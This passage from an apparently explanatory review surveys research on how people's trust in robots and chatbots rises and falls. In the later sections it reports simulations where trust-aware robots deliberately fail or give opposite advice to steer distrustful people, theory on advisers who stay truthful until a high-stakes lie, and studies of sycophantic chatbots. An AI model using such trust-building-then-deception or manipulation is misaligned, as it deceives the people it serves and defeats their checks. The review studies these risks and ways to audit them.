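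For trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time to remain stable, each failure must lower trust by as much as nine successes raise it. For a machine that is right 70% of the time, three failures must offset seven successes. To demonstrate a bias, researchers would have to find that failures have an even larger effect than these ratios imply, not just that a failure affects trust more than a success does.

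Two other results are harder to explain if trust simply follows the aid's record of successes and failures. The aid's errors lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same kind of error whether or not the participant followed it. Similarly, a household robot that announces the wrong appointment time would lose less trust if its owner happened to check the appointment card and arrived on time.

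The aid's successes also raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. The researchers attribute this to a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against themselves. The response could also be sensible, because a correct recommendation is more useful to someone who would otherwise have made a mistake, and it may show that the aid can handle difficult pictures.

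### Kinds of failure

Robot failures with the same consequences can damage trust by different amounts. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) conducted an online study in which 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after the first video, participants chose whether to bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the answers into a score from −5 (very confident in choosing the coin) to +5 (very confident in choosing the robot).

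| What the robot did in the first video | Change in score if it stopped there | Change in score if it then put the bottle in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.4 | +0.2 |
| Froze before picking up the bottle | −2.5 | +1.6 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| Made no error | Not applicable | +1.3 |

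Participants lost the most confidence in the robot when it appeared physically unable to do the job, and less when it smoothly did the wrong thing. The evidence for a difference between kinds of failure is weak, because each group had only about 30 people and the result did not meet the researchers' own standard after they corrected for running several tests.

The owner of the thermos might well be more annoyed to find it in the bin than to find the bottle still on the table, but 42% of viewers thought binning the thermos was a success. People's trust depends on the performance they perceive, so they cannot lower it after an error they do not recognise.

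Success also restored confidence without an apology. When the robot recovered from its failure within the same video, people's confidence did not detectably differ from that of people who had seen no failure. Those who saw only the failure regained confidence after watching two successful attempts. However, the participants were watching videos of somebody else's bottle, and they might have been less forgiving of a robot that had thrown away something of theirs.

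The way a machine presents itself can affect how far a loss of trust spreads. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tested simulated smart homes whose components spoke in either one shared voice or four different ones. When one component became less reliable, people who heard one voice changed their trust in all the components, while people who heard four voices lost trust only in that component.

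Separate voices therefore seem to help people form what Lee and See call functionally specific trust. But the number of voices did not affect how people used the system in this experiment.

### Apologies, explanations and denials

Robots that can talk can also use words to try to regain trust after a failure. Anything a machine says or does for this purpose is called trust repair, and several recent experiments have tested whether words work.

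In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm, a small screen and a speaker. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. After a success, the robot showed a happy face and confirmed that it had finished. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

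| Moment of measurement | Mean trust when fetching bricks (0–100) | Mean trust when counting bricks (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | Not measured separately |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

When the robot was fetching bricks, the failure lowered trust by 19.5 points, and trust rose by 8.6 points after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the loss. When the robot was counting bricks, 38% of the loss was recovered.

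These figures do not show how much the apology helped, because every participant received it. Some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the annoyance faded, or because people gave more moderate answers when they filled in the same questionnaire again. A comparison group whose robot stayed silent after the failure would have separated the apology's effect from these other causes. The experiment also combined the apology with a sad face and a request for another chance, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

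Ratings on the individual questions recovered unevenly. After the first failure, agreement that the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. After the apology, ratings of its friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence and consistency only reached the low 60s. This is reasonable, because an apology is evidence of good manners but is little evidence that the robot will bring the right brick next time.

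#### Comparing different messages

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared messages a robot gave after its failures in a simulated hospital. On each of 60 trials, participants either sent the robot to deliver medicine by itself, which succeeded 75% of the time, or steered it by hand. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, gave a longer one that included how staff were fixing the problem, apologised and promised to do better, or denied responsibility.

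The researchers fitted a statistical model that used people's choices to estimate whether their trust was high or low and how likely it was to switch between the two.

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

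By these estimates, denial was the best of the messages at preventing a loss of trust, and a long explanation was the best at restoring it. But successful deliveries did more to restore trust than any of them, with a 21% chance of moving someone from low to high trust.

The differences between messages are uncertain because the model used data from only 16 people, who together completed 960 trials. Even if they had always sent the robot by itself, it would have failed about 240 times, or roughly 60 times for each message. The difference between a 10% and a 4% chance of restoring trust could come from one or two events. The study also had no control group without a message, so it can at most show how the messages compare with one another.

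The scoring system also gives reason to question whether repairing trust was desirable. Participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered the medicine successfully and lost 100 when it failed. On average, sending the robot alone earned them 12.5 points per delivery, compared with 30 for each delivery by hand. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match delivery by hand, yet people in the high-trust state sent it alone on all the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones.

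Some participants may have thought the lost points were worth the saved effort. But for anyone following the instruction to maximise their score, a message that kept trust high encouraged the wrong choice. The robot's chance of failing the next delivery was still one in four, whatever it had said about the last one. A truthful explanation of when the robot is likely to fail can improve calibration. Denials and promises that make people feel better about an unchanged robot can produce overtrust. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot really was at fault.

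### Complacency

High trust can also affect how carefully people watch a machine. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with a flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants noticed the malfunctions the system missed.

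For some people, the automated system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. The researchers interpret this as complacency, meaning that people check a machine less when it has worked consistently.

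High reliability alone does not explain the result, because some of the constant systems had low reliability. People may have stayed alert with the variable system because they could not form a fixed idea of how much checking it needed.

Complacency also depended on having other tasks. Participants who only had to watch for malfunctions detected them efficiently, and variations in the system's reliability made no difference. People in the main experiment could therefore notice the failures, but their attention was on other tasks. An experiment that gives participants nothing else to do could overestimate how well busy people would supervise the same machine.

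*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice cannot overcome it.

In the last of his four pasteurisation experiments, Lee examined which information operators looked at and found that they monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Checking trusted automation less is partly a sensible use of time, because an operator who watches a good pump has less time for a bad one. Whether it amounts to complacency depends on how often the trusted automation fails and how serious a missed failure would be.

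Checking less can also lead operators to overestimate a machine's reliability. Suppose a machine makes 5 errors in every 100 tasks, and its errors go unnoticed unless the operator checks. An operator who checks every task sees all 5, while one who checks a random fifth sees 1 on average. If the second operator judges the machine only by the checked tasks, the estimate will still be about 95%, which is correct. But if they count every unchecked task as a success, the machine will seem to be right 99% of the time. They may then check even less, widening the gap between apparent and actual reliability until an error has consequences that nobody can miss, as in some real accidents.

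## Theory: how a record becomes trust, and when betraying it pays

The operator studies track trust through particular experiments, but they don't show how much one more failure should matter to someone who has already seen a hundred successes. That can be calculated with a formula. The usual formulas assume a machine either works or fails, as the pumps in the simulated dairy did. But an adviser with aims of its own can choose when to be right, and economists have a separate theory for such advisers.

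### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two running totals. One total, α, stands for good experience with the machine, and the other, β, for bad experience. Trust is the good experience as a share of the whole:

$$\text{Trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. Both totals start above zero because people have some opinion of a machine before they use it. The formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). The curve narrows as the totals grow, so predictions become more definite as a person gains experience.

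Suppose the new owner of a household robot starts with α at 100 and β at 50. Each success adds 20, and each failure adds 50.

| What the owner has seen | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Ten successes | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
| Then one failure | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Then 15 more successes | 600 | 100 | 0.86 |

The one failure cancels more than half of the trust that ten successes had added. The failure doubled β, so α has to double as well for trust to recover, which takes 15 more successes.

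The same failure lowers trust less when the record is longer. After 100 successes, a failure lowers trust only from 0.98 to 0.95. But a full recovery then takes 105 successes, because α has to double from 2,100.

With equal weights, the formula would be a running average. Weighting failures more heavily biases it against them, and in the example one failure counts as much as two and a half successes. A success can still change trust more than a failure does. When the owner's totals add up to 150, this happens if trust is below about 0.32, because the owner already expects the robot to fail.

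The formula also gives the level at which trust eventually settles. Over *n* tasks, a robot that is right a share *r* of the time adds *r·n·w_s* to α and (1 − *r*)*·n·w_f* to β. As *n* grows, these amounts dwarf the starting totals. Leaving out the starting totals and cancelling *n* gives:

$$\text{Long-run trust} = \frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

For a robot that is right 90% of the time, long-run trust is 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. For one that is right 70% of the time it is 0.48, and for one that is right 99% of the time it is 0.98. Long-run trust would equal reliability if successes and failures had equal weight. The extra weight on failures keeps trust below reliability, however long the owner uses the robot.

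A trust rating is not necessarily a forecast, so what looks like permanent undertrust here may not be. An owner may know that the robot is right nine times in ten and still rate their trust at 0.78 because the one wrong reminder causes so much trouble. In Guo and Yang's experiment testing the formula, participants rated the machine's reliability and their trust in it separately.

### How well the formula fits people

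Guo and Yang tested the formula on ratings from 39 people who had each supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, they estimated the starting totals and weights using data from the other 38 people, along with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The predictions had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a third model, designed to use people's behaviour as well as the machine's record.

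The comparison was somewhat unfair to the third model because Guo and Yang gave all three only the machine's record of successes and failures. Predictions were also less accurate when people reported their trust less often, with an error of 0.059 for a rating every second trial and 0.085 for one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang did not compare the formula with the simplest rule, which is to repeat a person's latest rating. That rule would work well for anyone whose trust had settled.

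The formula failed for some people, and Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers", named after Bayes' rule for revising beliefs using evidence, were those whose trust followed the formula. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely from trial to trial. "Disbelievers" kept reporting low trust whatever the machine did, and four people almost always gave it very low ratings.

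In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) found the same three types among 130 people working with a less reliable machine. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector told them whether drone photographs showed a threat. The detector was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the participant. People could follow its advice or leave the joystick task to look at the photographs themselves.

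| Type | People | Followed the detector without checking | Checked the photographs | Average score for spotting threats (out of 500) | Average score for the joystick task (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 42% | 51% | 387 | 695 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 18% | 78% | 402 | 562 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 40% | 54% | 375 | 712 |

Disbelievers checked far more often but were not detectably better at spotting threats, and they did worse at the joystick task. They also had lower expectations of automation before they started, so a good record may do little to make such people trust it.

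The three types are less distinct than their names imply. Both studies grouped people partly by how badly the formula predicted their ratings, so an oscillator is to some extent someone the formula doesn't fit. Chung and Yang also predicted people's types from their personality and attitudes, and were right 70% of the time. Calling all 130 people Bayesian decision makers would have been right equally often, for 91 of them, but would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator.

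The two studies differ on whether failures weigh more than successes. Guo and Yang found that failures weighed more for most people. Among Chung and Yang's Bayesian decision makers, successes weighed more on average (2.21, compared with 1.88 for failures), while disbelievers gave failures about 15 times the weight of successes. Perhaps failures bother people less when a machine fails on a third of its tasks.

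Trust also changed much more slowly than in the household example. With the average values for Chung and Yang's Bayesian decision makers, a first failure would lower trust by only about 0.003, compared with 0.17 for the household robot's owner. The household example illustrates the formula but exaggerates how much a single event affects most people.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends on what the user counts as a success or a failure, which may differ from the machine's real record. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assumed people learn the result immediately after each task. Suppose the household robot is right 90% of the time, but its owner notices only half of its errors and counts the rest as successes. Trust then settles at 0.88 instead of 0.78. If the owner never notices an error, trust approaches 1 no matter how often the robot is wrong.

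Guo and Yang also assumed that the machine's ability stays the same. Suppose the robot succeeds 100 times in a row, and then a software update leaves it right only half the time. By the formula, the owner's trust would stay above 0.5 for another 136 tasks, about 68 of them failures. A new owner's trust would fall below 0.5 within four tasks. Real owners would probably react sooner, because they can guess that the update broke something. The formula gives a success from last year the same weight as one from this morning, whereas in Lee and Moray's time-series model the effect of old experience fades.

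A single trust figure also cannot show that someone trusts one function of a machine more than another. Chung and Yang's least reliable detector was right 62% of the time overall, but only 8 of its 44 danger alerts were correct, compared with 54 of its 56 all-clears. *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* (2019) partly addresses this with a model that distinguishes missed threats from false alarms. Its data came from experiments with 581 and 333 people, in which Americans were more sensitive to misses than Indians were.

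Guo and Yang's formula also ignores stakes, so a correct reminder to put the bins out raises trust as much as correct advice about an operation. This does little harm if the robot is designed to give the best advice it can on both, but it is dangerous if someone has designed the robot to be right about the bins so that its owner will believe it about the operation.

### Why an opposed adviser tells the truth

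Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose interests may match or oppose the listener's. The listener can learn which only from the adviser's conduct. Even an opposed adviser therefore has a reason to be accurate, because good advice earns a reputation that will make a later lie believable. Sobel calls using up the reputation on such a lie "cashing in."

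An opposed adviser may therefore tell the truth while the stakes are low and lie when they are high. Suppose a listener faces nine decisions worth £1 each and then one worth £100, and the adviser gains whatever the listener loses. A lie about the first decision earns the adviser £1, but the listener discovers it and stops listening, so the adviser cannot lie about the £100 decision. Telling the truth nine times costs the adviser £9 but makes the £100 lie possible.

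Waiting to lie is worthwhile only if the adviser expects a large enough opportunity later. If the £100 decision had only a 1 in 200 chance of coming up, waiting for it would be worth 50p on average, and the adviser would do better to lie about £1 straight away. The big lie also has to be believable. A listener who understands the adviser's position will become more careful as the stakes rise, and will follow the advice on the £100 decision only if the adviser still seems likely enough to be friendly.

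In the meantime, the listener gets nine pieces of good advice. Sobel uses the same reasoning to explain why people can work together for years without a binding contract. Each has a reputation to protect, so they may behave well even without goodwill towards each other.

This theory applies even to a robot with no interests of its own, because its maker's interests can play the same part. For example, a company that earns a commission on dental treatment profits from a robot that gives accurate information about appointments but biased advice about which treatment to buy. *The Confidence Game* (2026) draws on Sobel's theory and later work on reputation to study people who delegate tasks to AI agents that may misstate how confident they are.

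### Evidence of competence and evidence of intent

Return to the owner whose trust rose to 0.86 after ten correct answers. Suppose all ten concerned small matters, and the owner began by giving even odds that the robot was on their side. For simplicity, assume that a friendly robot is always right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is friendly after ten correct answers is:

$$P(\text{friendly}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,(1-q)^{10}}$$

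Here *q* is how often an opposed robot would lie about small matters.

| How often an opposed robot lies about small matters | Its chance of giving ten right answers | Probability that the robot is friendly, after ten right answers | Trust by the counting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 20% of the time | 11% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Half the time | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.86 |

The counting formula gives the same level of trust in every row because it uses only the number of successes. The probability that the robot is friendly also depends on what an opposed robot would have done, which the owner cannot observe. Someone designing a robot to deceive has good reason to make it truthful about small matters, so that its record looks like a friendly robot's. If the owner assumes that an opposed robot would lie about these matters 20% of the time, when in fact it never would, they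 will be 90% sure that the robot is friendly even though its record is no evidence of that.

Ten right answers are better evidence that a robot is competent than that its interests match the user's. A robot without access to the dentist's bookings will soon name a wrong time, whatever its maker wants, but one with access can choose to answer correctly even if its interests oppose the user's.

The best evidence of intent comes from occasions when an adviser could have gained by lying. Suppose the dental company's robot tells its owner that an expensive treatment is unnecessary, and an opposed robot would have recommended it 90% of the time. That one answer raises the probability that the robot is friendly from 0.50 to 0.91, slightly more than ten right answers do in the second row of the table. It is still not proof, because an opposed robot might give up a medium-sized gain to preserve its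 reputation and use it for a larger gain later.

#### A test with truthful machines and lying people

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested whether people tell the truth to prepare for a later lie and whether others anticipate this. In each of twenty rounds, a sender told a receiver about a fact the receiver could not see. The receiver acted on the message and then learned whether it was true. One round counted for more than the others. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were people who benefited when the receiver got it wrong (Ettinger and Jehiel, working paper, 2016).

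About a quarter of the time, the human senders told the truth until the important round and then lied. This paid better than the other strategies that Ettinger and Jehiel observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie were no more cautious in the important round.

The receivers were too confident, even by simple arithmetic. In the main version of the experiment, a fifth of the senders were machines. Out of 100 senders, about 20 would be truthful machines, and another 20 (a quarter of the 80 people) would have a perfect record and then lie in the important round. A receiver who knew those rates should have given a sender with a perfect record only about even odds of telling the truth in that round. Any other people who told the truth until then and lied would make the odds worse.

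The results would have been different if everyone had reasoned perfectly and expected others to do the same. Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results by assuming that three-quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely, lumping different situations together instead of asking what a hostile sender would do in each. The counting formula lumps rounds together in the same way, so people whose trust follows it may be easy to deceive. However, the participants were strangers playing for small sums, while a homeowner may have other information about a robot and its maker.

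### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can use a model of trust to decide what to do. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a robot, which cleared a table with a human partner. The table held three sealed plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

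| Object | Points if the robot succeeds | Points if it fails | Points if the person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

A person who wants the most points should let the robot try a bottle however little they trust it, because a failure loses no points. They should let it take the can only if they think its chance of success is above two-thirds, and the glass only if they think it is above three-quarters. The robot can therefore safely use the bottles to build the trust it needs for the glass.

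The robot worked out this order itself. The researchers first had 222 people watch videos of the robot online, and used their answers to estimate how successes and failures changed trust and how trust affected the decision to step in. The robot could not observe trust directly, so it kept an estimate on a scale from 1 to 7 and updated it after each move. It then chose the sequence of moves with the highest expected total score, which started with the bottles and left the glass until last.

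Chen and colleagues compared this plan with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can when the robot planned around trust. In a laboratory test with 20 people and a real robot, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Average trust rose similarly under both plans, so the advantage came mainly from leaving the risky objects until people had seen the robot succeed.

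The robot never failed in these experiments, so more trust was always better. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try the glass would lose 7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. When they allowed the robot to fail on purpose and made success with the bottles less valuable, its best plan was to try the can first to test whether the person would step in. If the person didn't, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust before it reached for the glass.

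This plan scored −1.33 on average, compared with −1.67 for a plan that tried to maximise trust. The difference was small, and no people took part. But the simulation shows that high trust is not always good for the person, and that a robot can make itself look less competent than it is. The staged failures were misleading even though they served the person's interests. A robot that could talk might instead say that it often drops glasses, although Chen and colleagues warn that people may ignore this after a long run of successes.

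The same planning method would work for a maker whose interests differ from the user's. If the points measured the maker's commission, the robot might give correct reminders until its estimate of the owner's trust was high enough, and then recommend an expensive treatment. It would be following the strategy of Sobel's opposed adviser without anyone having programmed it to deceive. Chen and colleagues assume that the person and the robot have the same goal and that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, so trust depends mainly on perceived ability. That is reasonable for clearing a table, but people who judge only ability are also the easiest to exploit.

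#### When distrust is useful to the robot

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes another simulation, in which a robot sometimes did better when its human partner distrusted it. The robot helped the person search 15 sites for threats. At each site, it scanned for danger and advised the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The gear slowed the person down, but a threat would harm them if they weren't wearing it. The simulation updated the person's trust with Guo and Yang's formula, and more trust made them more likely to follow the advice.

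The robot advised people honestly when it assumed that anyone who did not follow its advice would ignore it and use their own judgement, but manipulated them when it assumed that they would do the opposite. Under the second assumption, someone whose trust is 0.2 would do the opposite 80% of the time, so a robot that wants them to wear the gear should advise against it. If a threat appears, the bad advice lowers their trust further and makes their response even more predictable.

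Under this assumption, a person who is almost certain to do the opposite is as useful to the robot as one who is almost certain to obey. The robot has the least control when trust is 0.5. From there, it can gain control faster by lowering trust than by raising it, because a failure has twice the weight of a success. If α and β are both 75, for instance, one success raises trust to 0.53 and one failure lowers it to 0.44.

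To discourage this, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus for advice that increased trust. The table shows average results when trust started at 0.33 and the robot's threat detection was accurate. All the scores are losses, so closer to zero is better.

| What the robot assumed and aimed for | Score if distrustful people do the opposite | Score if they use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
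| Assumed they do the opposite; aimed only for the best score | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Assumed they do the opposite; also got a bonus for gaining trust | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Assumed they use their own judgement; aimed only for the best score | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Manipulation gave the best score when the robot was right about how people behave, but backfired when people used their own judgement. The bonus made the robot honest in most situations, but lowered the score somewhat if people really did the opposite. When trust started at 0.67 instead, the bonus barely lowered the score.

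The bonus did not stop the manipulation at the last site. Guo and colleagues had made the bonus shrink from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the fifteenth, when no later site remained where trust could be useful. Sobel's adviser faces the same situation at the final decision, when a reputation has no further value.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether people do the opposite of what a robot says when they distrust it. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes do this with each other, but they did not test it with robots. In most settings, people seem more likely to use their own judgement instead, and the robot in the study had no reason to manipulate people who did that.

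### Repeated dealings

One reply to Sobel's warning is that most relationships have no obvious last round. Suppose a robot's maker earns £5 a month from each customer, and each month there is a 98% chance that the customer will stay for another. The maker can expect to earn about £245 more from that customer. This prospect would discourage the maker from telling a lie that earns £200 and loses the customer, but not one that earns £300. If the chance of staying falls to 90%, the maker can expect only £45 more, and lies that earn much less become worthwhile.

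A maker with many customers has more to lose from lying, because one exposed lie could drive thousands of them away. It could also gain more, because it can tell them all the same lie at once.

The threat of leaving also has to be credible. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines the rule "fool me once, shame on you", by which a listener stops believing an adviser after a lie. If both would gain from resuming the relationship, the adviser can apologise and propose a fresh start, and the listener has reason to agree. An adviser who expects forgiveness has less to fear from getting caught. The paper proves that when the two can renegotiate like this, the listener cannot get close to the best result a firm threat would secure, however long the relationship lasts. The robot apologies that restored some trust in the operator studies could therefore weaken an owner's protection against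 deliberate lies.

Reputation also deters only lies that people can discover. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) ran an experiment in which experts made announcements to investors, who could later detect some lies but not the deniable ones. Experts with a reputation to protect told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Competition between experts did not protect investors either, and without reputations it led to more of the riskier lies.

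In the example of the robot's maker, if a lie has only a 50% chance of discovery, the maker expects to lose £122.50 of future business instead of £245, so the lie is profitable if it earns more than £122.50. The expected loss may be even smaller for a biased recommendation of an expensive treatment, because the owner never finds out what would have happened without the treatment.

### Audits and high-stakes checks

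An auditor who compares a sample of the advice with the truth can expose lies that the listener would miss. But a random sample is a poor way to catch an adviser who lies only when the stakes are high. If a robot gives 100 pieces of advice, five of them about large decisions, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 58% chance of missing all five. Checking just those five takes half as many checks and misses none of them. The auditor should still check some of the others unpredictably, or the robot's maker could safely cheat on decisions just too small to be checked.

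Audits can also discourage exaggerated confidence. *The Confidence Game* explains that a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it does not. An adviser who is 70% sure has an average penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. But the rule works only on answers that someone eventually checks, and only if the adviser gains more from a good score than from lying.

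Sobel's theory also gives listeners a reason to check a machine according to the stakes of each decision. In practice, people tend to check less as the machine's good record grows, whatever the next decision is about. Suppose ten right answers have made an owner 90% sure that the robot is friendly, and a wrong decision about treatment would cost £500. If an opposed robot would certainly lie about the treatment, following the robot without checking costs the owner £50 on average. If the ten answers revealed nothing about intent, the owner is still only 50% sure and the average cost is £250. A £20 second opinion is worth paying for in either case.

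The second opinion also protects against honest mistakes, because large decisions are often unusual and a good record on routine decisions is weak evidence of competence at unusual ones. It must come from a source with different interests, so a dentist who pays the robot's maker for referrals would be a poor choice. Owners may also do better if they decide in advance which decisions they will always check. Most receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment saw no reason for caution in the round that mattered most, and an owner whose robot has never been wrong may feel the same way about an expensive treatment.

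## Repeated advice from chatbots whose answers are hard to check

Checking advice according to its stakes works only if people can find out whether the advice was right. When a pump failed in the simulated dairy, the operator saw the effect within the same trial. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs, how to treat a stiff shoulder or why a war began may never learn whether the answer was correct.

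### Why a chatbot's record is hard to judge

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why users get so little feedback. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial or dietary advice take time to appear and also depend on other things. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the chatbot's covering letter was bad or the other candidates were better. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

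Success can also be hard to define. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that people in classic studies accepted or overrode a single recommendation, whereas chatbot users reword their questions, ask for changes and combine parts of several replies. If the finished text contains a mistake, the user may not know whether they or the chatbot introduced it.

The answers that people can check are a biased sample of a chatbot's answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions. They can easily check 70 of the answers, such as spellings and unit conversions, and the chatbot gets 69 of those right. The other 30 questions are about tax and medicine, and it gets 21 right. The user sees a record of nearly 99%, but the chatbot is right only 70% of the time on the questions where they depend on it most. Under a formula that counts successes and failures, such as Guo and Yang's, trust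 built on the first group would carry over to the second.

### Length and stated confidence

Without a usable record, people have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. The 301 participants each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. As described, the procedure gave them no feedback on which answers were right.

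The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer and is not normally shown to users. To measure how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. With guessing, the result would be 50%. It was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence, but only 59% to 60% for the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The explanations therefore left out information that would have helped people decide which answers to believe.

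People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right, and participants may have expected an easier mix. But the mix of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

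In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. People gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and higher ones when it was long. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

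Both problems became smaller when the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An honest warning is therefore most useful to someone who can consult another source.

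### Agreement and satisfaction

People may also trust a chatbot because it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people reported more trust in a sycophantic model, one that readily affirms what its users already think. They rated it higher on capability and reliability, and also on morality and integrity. Agreement therefore seems to affect how people judge a machine's purpose as well as its performance, although it is poor evidence of either.

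An ordinary chatbot may already gain trust by agreeing with people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an ordinary chatbot higher on average than one with an "objective" persona, both for trust (4.26 versus 3.73 out of 5) and for satisfaction (4.41 versus 3.76). Two deliberately sycophantic versions did not differ detectably from the ordinary one. Participants also found the objective persona less respectful, so they may have disliked its tone rather than its lack of agreement. Either way, a company choosing between these versions by satisfaction ratings would have a reason to avoid the objective one, even if its answers were better.

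Agreeable answers can make people more certain without making them more accurate, even if every answer is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this with a model of a user trying to discover a rule from examples. Suppose the real rule for a series of numbers is "any increasing numbers", but the user suspects "even numbers that go up by two". An agreeable chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules. If the user thinks the chatbot picked this example at random from everything the real rule allows, they will take it as strong evidence for the narrower rule, because so few series would fit that rule by chance. More examples of the same kind make them more certain. In the accompanying experiment, people who were given random examples of the real rule saw numbers that contradicted their guess, while people who used the sycophantic chatbot never did.

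These studies of agreement measured how much trust or certainty people reported. They don't show that someone who trusts a chatbot because it is agreeable will later follow its bad advice on another subject.

### Abandoning a machine after a visible error

People react differently when they can see a machine's mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this with a statistical model that made forecasts. In five studies with 2,367 people, the task was to predict either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw 10 or 15 forecasts by the model, a human (usually themselves) or both, along with the true results, while others saw none. They all then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

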